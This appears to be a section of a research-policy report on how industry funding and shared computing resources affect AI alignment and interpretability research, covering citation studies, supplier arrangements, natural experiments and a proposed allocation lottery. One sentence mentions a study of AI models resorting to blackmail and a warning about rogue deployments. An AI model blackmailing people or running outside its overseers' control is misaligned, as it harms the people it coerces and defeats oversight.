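Gnewuch and Ruas examined the funding acknowledgements of about 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite one another. But companies may choose to fund researchers who were already successful, and the study does not count unacknowledged support or examine what the papers concluded.

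*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on research topics. It compares 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and left most work on ethics and bias to universities. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes issues in everyday use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical advice.

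The small gap could mean that academics follow industry's lead, or that each group has its own reasons for publishing little on these subjects. Universities also lack data on how people use the models. The study compares employers, so it cannot show what happens when a company funds a professor. It suggests that alignment is less likely to be neglected than some neighbouring fields, because companies want it too. Questions about how a company's finished product behaves with real users are probably most at risk.

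Social media research may be an example of companies influencing a research agenda. Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied 295 papers in leading journals and found that 49% had an author whose recent ties to a technology company would normally have to be disclosed under the journal's rules. Such ties were visible in only 20% of the papers. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. This pattern would be expected if companies preferred studies of users to studies of their products, but companies may also have supported people who already worked on those subjects. The data cannot separate the two explanations.

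None of these three studies compares the conclusions of funded and unfunded AI papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite reviews in other fields, including medicine and nutrition, that found industry-linked research more favourable to industry. AI research may follow the same pattern. One way to test this would be to give several groups the same model and question, randomly choose which ones receive the developer's credits, and have reviewers who do not know the funding source compare the conclusions.

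### The case for taking company help

Some of this research would not exist without companies. Wagner, despite his criticism, said the academics wrote papers they could not have written without Meta. Neil Malhotra, one of the participants, defended the project in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*. He said his team was independent, and that unless researchers work with companies, those who want company data must wait for the law to change or give up on the research. Researchers who want Anthropic's conversation data or activations from closed models face the same choice.

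Researchers with company support have also published uncomfortable findings, such as the Anthropic fellows' blackmail study and METR's warning about rogue deployments. These results suggest that accepting such support does not always keep researchers silent.

These examples are weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic has long said that advanced AI could be dangerous, so a study of dangerous behaviour may suit its public position. It would be a harder test if a group that needed a company's permission to continue its work published a finding that hurt the company's sales or contradicted its safety claims. Outsiders also cannot count the studies a company has turned down.

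Academics can sometimes work without a company's help. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (Tucker and Allen, 2025) discusses work that tests changes to a social media feed without the platform's cooperation. Open-weight models give AI researchers a similar option for many questions. Company help is most valuable for the remaining questions, where the company also has the most bargaining power.

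### Five questions to ask a supplier

These questions compare four arrangements that alignment and interpretability researchers already use:

| | NAIRR | NDIF | Alignment Project | Anthropic Insights pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the work? | Researchers propose it. Reviewers and a committee of suppliers decide | Researchers, within the models and tools NDIF supports | Researchers propose it. AISI shortlists and expert panels decide | Anthropic chose the groups, which wrote the questions |
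| Who runs it? | Researchers, on machines owned by others | NDIF's servers run the researchers' code | The funded teams | Anthropic's staff, using Claude |
| Who may publish? | Researchers, who must share their results openly | Researchers, with no known veto | Researchers, with no known veto | The groups, after Anthropic's review on four grounds |
| Who can withdraw support? | Federal agencies and company donors | NSF and the computing centre. Model owners can refuse permission | AISI, and suppliers of credits | Anthropic |
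| Who pays next year? | NSF funds operations for five years. Computing depends on agencies and donors | NSF, while its 2024 award lasts | No second round confirmed | Anthropic, which has promised no second round |

NDIF gives researchers the most day-to-day freedom, because they can test an idea without asking a committee. Its staff still influence the field by deciding which models to keep loaded. A group that wants to study a different model can request it, but using one that is already running is more convenient.

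Much of the Alignment Project's support, by contrast, is money, so a university with a grant can hire people and rent computers from any supplier. OpenAI provided only about a fifth of the total, and pooling the money weakens any one company's influence over a particular grant. A team is more likely to face pressure when it applies for its next grant, especially if there are few other funders.

Anthropic is listed in every column for its own pilot. The findings may well be right, but no other group can repeat the studies on the same conversations unless Anthropic agrees. Outsiders can, however, use the published clusters to check how the researchers interpreted their results.

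Researchers rarely have enough bargaining power to change all five answers, so they should start with those that are easiest for a supplier to change. A supplier could agree to let a group finish its current study before access ends, and to let the group say publicly what the supplier had refused. Neither promise would demand much of the supplier or expose any secrets. Funding for next year is harder to secure, because a company can seldom commit it that far ahead and a government may change its mind.

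## Does shared infrastructure lead to more or better research?

Sharing probably leads to more research by a wider range of people when researchers can copy the shared resource, as they can with cell lines, laboratory mice or satellite images. The evidence is much weaker for computing time. Universities with more of it publish more, but they also tend to be larger and richer. No published study measures how much NAIRR, NDIF or any similar service adds to alignment or interpretability research.

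### Why users' papers do not settle the question

Most programmes choose applicants who look likely to succeed. NAIRR, for example, favours teams that already have experience and funding, and such teams would probably have published something without an allocation. A comparison between winners and losers therefore mixes two things:

Observed difference = effect of access + difference that would have existed anyway

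Suppose 100 teams apply for 20 allocations of computing time. Without an allocation, the 20 strongest teams would each publish four papers, and the other 80 would each publish two. If reviewers pick the 20 strongest and the computing time makes no difference, the winners still publish twice as many papers per team as the losers.

The comparison can also understate how useful access was. Some losers find computing time elsewhere and others use software that the winners release, both of which raise the losers' output.

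### What the programmes count

In April 2026, NDIF listed 32 papers as research using its service. It asks people who use NDIF or NNsight to cite the paper that introduced both and to email the team when they publish. NDIF also has an automated tool that catalogues papers "citing or using" either one. If the list of 32 follows the same rule, it may include papers from groups that ran NNsight on their own GPUs, or papers that mention NDIF only as background.

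The CAIS cluster's web page had just over 50 entries in September 2025 and linked to a Google Scholar profile for papers from research the cluster had supported. Several entries name Dan Hendrycks, a CAIS co-founder, so not all the entries are outside users' work. The page marks every entry as under review, including one that won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023, so it is not a reliable record of how many were published.

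For NAIRR, NSF's two-year summary gives numbers of teams and students but no total for papers, and no separate count for safety projects.

A much better documented count comes from ARCHER2, a British supercomputer that academics use mainly for engineering, materials and environmental science. Herr (2025), in *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2*, started with 209 research grants whose applications or later reports mentioned the machine. Herr then matched the papers reported under those grants to a public database and kept the 2,142 published since 2022. A paper could therefore be counted even if the research behind it didn't use ARCHER2.

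| Programme | Papers reported | How a paper comes to be counted |
|---|---|---|
| NDIF | 32 | Users report it, or a search finds a paper that cites or uses the software |
| CAIS cluster | Just over 50 entries | CAIS lists it as supported by the cluster |
| NAIRR | No total in the two-year summary | Not applicable |
| ARCHER2 | 2,142 | A grant that mentioned the machine reported it |

Other researchers cited the ARCHER2 papers 2.6 times as often as the average paper from the same field and year. But the authors had all won competitive grants, so their papers would probably have had above-average citations even without ARCHER2.

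Herr also asked users what they would have done without the machine, which is closer to the right question. Of about 190 who answered, 80% strongly agreed that ARCHER2 had enabled work they could not otherwise have done. Users can judge fairly well which simulations would not have fitted on a smaller machine, but they are less able to judge what they would have worked on instead, and they have an interest in the government buying a replacement. Like this survey, the eDIF pilot's user ratings and the publication rate of Anthropic's fellows lack a comparison group.

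Adding programmes' totals together can double-count papers, because a paper that used two services appears in both totals. Snapp-Childs and colleagues make a similar point about XSEDE. It cost NSF $200 million over its last six years and supported projects with $4.5 billion in grants, but other facilities supported many of the same projects and could count them too.

### Do universities with supercomputers publish more?

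Apon, Ngo and colleagues (2010), in *High Performance Computing Instrumentation and Research Productivity in U.S. Universities*, used the Top 500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, to compare about 200 universities. They measured each university against its own past, which removes the effect of fixed differences such as age and reputation. Each additional appearance on the list was associated with about 60 more papers that year (plausible range 19 to 100), 13 more the next year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 63 fewer the year after. Together, these estimates imply that a university that appeared once would gain about ten papers over three years.

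Apon and colleagues conclude that supercomputers lose their value quickly and that universities need to keep investing. But research and peer review take time, so a new machine is unlikely to account for 60 papers in the year it joins the ranking. Another possible explanation is that universities whose research was already growing both published more and bought supercomputers. The study used student numbers to address a similar problem in its funding data, but made no equivalent correction for the supercomputers.

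A later study, *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities* (Apon and Ngo, 2014), measured, subject by subject, how efficiently departments turned their resources into research. Local supercomputers were associated with greater efficiency in chemistry, civil engineering, physics and history, but not in computer science, economics or English. According to HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015), chemistry departments with access to a top machine were twice as efficient as those without, and civil engineering departments had a 35% advantage.

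Few historians needed a supercomputer, so the result for history suggests that the method may partly have picked up other advantages of the universities that owned one. The computer science data come from before large neural networks became dominant in the field, so the lack of an effect there is less discouraging for alignment research than a recent result would be.

Repeating these studies today would be difficult. Snapp-Childs and colleagues found only 15 systems owned and funded by American universities in the November 2024 ranking, which is too few for a useful comparison.

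### Machines or staff?

Smith, Gemmill and colleagues (2025), in *Application of the Cyberinfrastructure Production Function Model to R1 Institutions*, used a tool that economists developed for factories. A production function relates output to capital and labour. Here capital is the computing capacity a university runs centrally, in teraflops (trillions of calculations per second), and labour is what it spends on salaries for computing staff. With 86 yearly records from five American universities, the best fit was:

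Papers per year = 1,935 + 0.196 × teraflops + 1,369 × salaries in millions of dollars

An extra 100 teraflops is associated with about 20 more papers a year, and an extra $100,000 in salaries with about 137 more. Smith and colleagues find that staff account for two to three times as much of the variation in output as machines do.

The comparison per dollar is less clear. Snapp-Childs and colleagues estimate that $100,000 buys about 200 teraflops, which would be associated with 39 more papers a year. If the machine lasts five years, that is 196 papers, compared with 137 for one year of a specialist's salary. This ranking depends on how long the hardware lasts and excludes its running costs.

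These numbers, including the 137 papers associated with each new specialist, should not be read as effects. The most likely explanation is that universities published more, bought faster computers and hired more staff over the same years, so any two of these trends match. In an earlier analysis of Purdue University alone, computing capacity and salaries together explained about 94% of the variation in the number of papers, which would leave very little for everything else, including how many professors Purdue employed.

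The causation could also be reversed, since a university that wins more grants can afford a larger computing centre. Smith and colleagues use the same relationship to recommend how large a centre should be for a given amount of research.

The estimates also vary widely between universities. An extra $100,000 in salaries is associated with 15 more papers at one university and 134 more at another. At a third, where budgets rose and fell with changes of leadership, the study's summary gives 0.04 more papers, but its equation implies 23, so the summary figure looks like a copying error.

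The finding about staff is still worth following up because it fits the eDIF pilot, where users' problems involved software as much as a shortage of GPUs. A funder could test it by giving every team it accepts the same computing time and offering an engineer's help to a randomly chosen half.

### Do papers that use more computing get more citations?

A 2021 analysis by von Laszewski and colleagues suggested that papers written with XSEDE's help received more citations than similar papers. Snapp-Childs and colleagues, who describe this work, consider the idea worth investigating but warn of problems with data availability and with repeating the analysis. The 2021 analysis does not reliably estimate the effect.

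The language-processing papers that Chen and colleagues collected provide a better estimate. Ten times as much GPU capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking within its topic and year. On this estimate, a group that moved from one GPU to eight of the same type would rise from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. Adding GPU capability to the statistical model explained less than half a percent more of the variation in citations.

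The 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84–90% of all the reported GPU capability, but only 27–32% of the citations. Of these papers, 14.5% were among the most cited 10%, compared with 9.1% of the rest, but most of the highly cited papers came from groups with less hardware.

In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models accepted at eight conferences from 2022 to 2024. Institutions with more computing power tended to publish more and be cited more. The number of GPUs mattered less than their combined speed. The team says reputation, networks and other resources probably influence the relationship.

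Poor reporting makes both studies less reliable. Hao and colleagues found the GPU count in only about 17% of papers. When they compared authors' survey answers with 140 papers, 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated and 15% had used fewer. Such random errors usually make a relationship look weaker than it is, so the true link between computing and citations could be stronger than the 3.5-point estimate.

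Neither study provides much evidence about groups that cannot run their experiments at all. Going from four GPUs to eight may barely affect a group's citations, but having eleven could make it possible to study Llama 3.1 405B.

### What happened when other sciences opened up access

The strongest evidence comes from natural experiments, in which something unrelated to the quality of the research changes who has access. Researchers can then compare the affected work with similar unaffected work, before and after the change. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the extra change in the affected group is the effect of access.

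Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied biological resource centres, which store cell lines and other living materials, check that they are correctly labelled, and send them to any qualified laboratory. Centres tend to acquire important materials, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated their effect. Furman and Stern therefore used collections that moved to a centre years after the original papers were published, for reasons such as a loss of funding or a scientist's change of job. After the move, citations to those papers rose by more than half compared with similar papers, and the effect grew over time.

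Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, studied a change in legal access to genetically engineered mice. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering them, and many academics objected to its terms. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that made the mice easier for academics to use. Citations to papers on the affected mice then rose by roughly a fifth relative to papers on other engineered mice. Much of the increase came from researchers and institutions that had not worked with those mice before, and from new lines of research. Easier access did not reduce the creation of new kinds of mice, although defenders of strong patents might have feared it would.

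The third study concerns Landsat, the American satellite programme that has photographed the Earth since 1972. An image could cost thousands of dollars in the 1980s, but the government made them free in 2008. *Improving Data Access Democratizes and Diversifies Science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) examined about 24,000 papers covering nearly 3,000 locations. Lower prices and looser sharing rules substantially increased the amount and quality of research. Scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions benefited most. Newcomers often studied neglected places near their homes and introduced new topics.

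The mouse and satellite studies are the most useful for judging shared AI resources, because they looked at who did the additional research. An interpretability service that only helped well-equipped groups finish their work sooner would be less valuable than one that let new groups ask different questions.

### How far this carries over to models and computing time

Open weights are the closest match to these cases. Laboratories can share OLMo, as they can a satellite image, without leaving less for each other. Published weights, training data and feature dictionaries can therefore add to research without anyone giving anything up. Open models should also attract newcomers, provided the newcomers can run them.

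The biological resource centres also check and document their materials. Open-model projects such as Ai2's do something comparable when they publish checkpoints and training data. A group can then build on another group's result knowing that both used the same model.

Computing time is different because a GPU hour that NAIRR gives to one group is unavailable to any other. The gain for the field is the extra research that group does minus what the next applicant would have done with the same hours. The natural experiments do not measure this, since one researcher's use of the mice or images did not reduce anyone else's access. They support building more capacity only indirectly, by showing that researchers produce more when an obstacle disappears.

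NDIF falls between the two. Running another short experiment costs almost nothing when the service is quiet, but at busy times it delays other users, as it would on a supercomputer.

Computing power also takes more skill and setup to use than a satellite image does. A geographer who receives a free image can open it that afternoon, but a group with sixteen new GPUs may spend weeks getting its code to work. Free GPU hours could therefore benefit newcomers much less than free Landsat images did, unless someone helps them use the hardware.

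*Powering Innovation* (Wang, Quang Huynh and Tang, 2026) applies the before-and-after method to universities' high-performance computing platforms. Any study of this kind is hard to interpret because universities decide when to build, and a university that invests because its research is already expanding would have published more anyway.

Interruptions to access may offer cleaner tests, because their timing is often unrelated to the users' work. For instance, when companies paused their NAIRR offers, some planned projects may have lost a supplier while similar projects on federal machines continued. NSF could compare the two groups using its own records.

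### What an allocation lottery could show

Random draws like those in UKRI's 2026 call would remove the selection problem, but only a large draw could give a clear answer.

Suppose a funder has 100 borderline projects, gives computing time to a random 50 and counts every project's papers three years later. Assume that the number of papers per project has a standard deviation of 2, which means that projects typically differ from the average by about two papers. These inputs are invented for illustration. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically push the difference between the two groups, is:

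Standard error = 2 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.4 papers

The comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance threshold only if the true difference were at least about 2.8 standard errors, or 1.1 papers per project. If the losing projects averaged two papers each, the winning projects would need to average about 3.1.

| Projects in the draw | Standard error | Smallest difference found reliably |
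|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.57 papers | 1.6 papers |
| 100 | 0.40 papers | 1.1 papers |
| 200 | 0.28 papers | 0.8 papers |
| 500 | 0.18 papers | 0.5 papers |

An effect of 1.1 papers would be surprisingly large. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) estimated that a National Institutes of Health grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one extra paper over five years. They suggest that many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. Renting the 50,000 GPU hours in a UKRI allocation would cost $150,000 at $3 per hour, less than a tenth of the value of that grant. A draw among 100 projects could therefore easily miss a real benefit from the computing time.

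If half of the unsuccessful applicants get similar computing time elsewhere, the difference between them and the successful applicants halves, and the funder needs about four times as many projects to detect it. UKRI could have supported at most 160 projects in its whole call, so it would have to combine several rounds.

The analysis would also have to account for how the draw was run. Projects in different UKRI review pools could have different chances of winning, so winners should be compared with losers from the same pool. If officials skipped proposals that were too large for the remaining hours, big projects would lose more often, and winners and losers would no longer be alike.

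A general lottery would also provide little evidence about alignment. If five of the 100 projects were on alignment, that would be too few to distinguish any effect from chance. The Alignment Project would have been a better place to run a lottery, because it shortlisted 101 alignment proposals and funded 60. AISI could have funded the best 20 outright and drawn lots for the other 40 grants among the remaining 81 proposals. Under the same assumptions, that lottery could reliably have detected a difference of about 1.2 papers, though it would have tested the combined effect of money, advice and computing time.

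UKRI, NSF and AISI are not known to be planning such a study. It would cost little compared with the computing time. The funder would need to keep the list of who entered each draw, ask applicants for permission to follow their work, and publish its analysis method before anyone knew the results.

Even a perfect lottery would measure only the winners' advantage over the losers. If a winning team released a tool that the losers also used, both groups would benefit and the difference between them would shrink. To measure the effect on the whole field, a funder would have to track that sharing separately.

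### What to count instead of papers

Paper counts reward a group for dividing one result into three publications. They also give little credit for software. Hao and colleagues classified only 1.5% of the papers they studied as being about toolkits or infrastructure, though many other groups may depend on one good tool. Three other outcomes would say more about whether alignment and interpretability research had improved:

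- **Replications.** An independent team reruns a project's main experiment on the same weights and reports whether the result holds. The funder could choose a random sample of projects from both groups and pay for the reruns, so that famous results do not get all the attention.
- **Reuse of tools.** The funder counts outside groups whose published code uses the project's software, data or trained probes a year after release. It should exclude the original team's later papers and ignore downloads, which automated systems can inflate.
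- **Adoption by developers.** A company uses the project's test or finding when it trains, evaluates or monitors a model, and says so in public or confirms it to the funder. Companies may use academic work without acknowledging it, so this count will be too low.

These outcomes are rarer than papers, which makes them harder to study with a lottery. If developers adopted findings from 10% of the losing projects, a lottery among 100 projects would reliably detect an effect only if they adopted findings from about 32% or more of the winning ones. A funder could get more information from each project by asking experts to score the project's usefulness from 0 to 10 without knowing whether it won. The experts would need a lot of time to read the work, but 100 projects is a manageable number.

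A count after one year would favour quick studies of small models, but waiting five years would leave it too late to influence the next machine. Funders could reasonably check after 18 months, mainly to see whether teams had completed the experiments they proposed, and again after three years to see whether anyone else had used the results.
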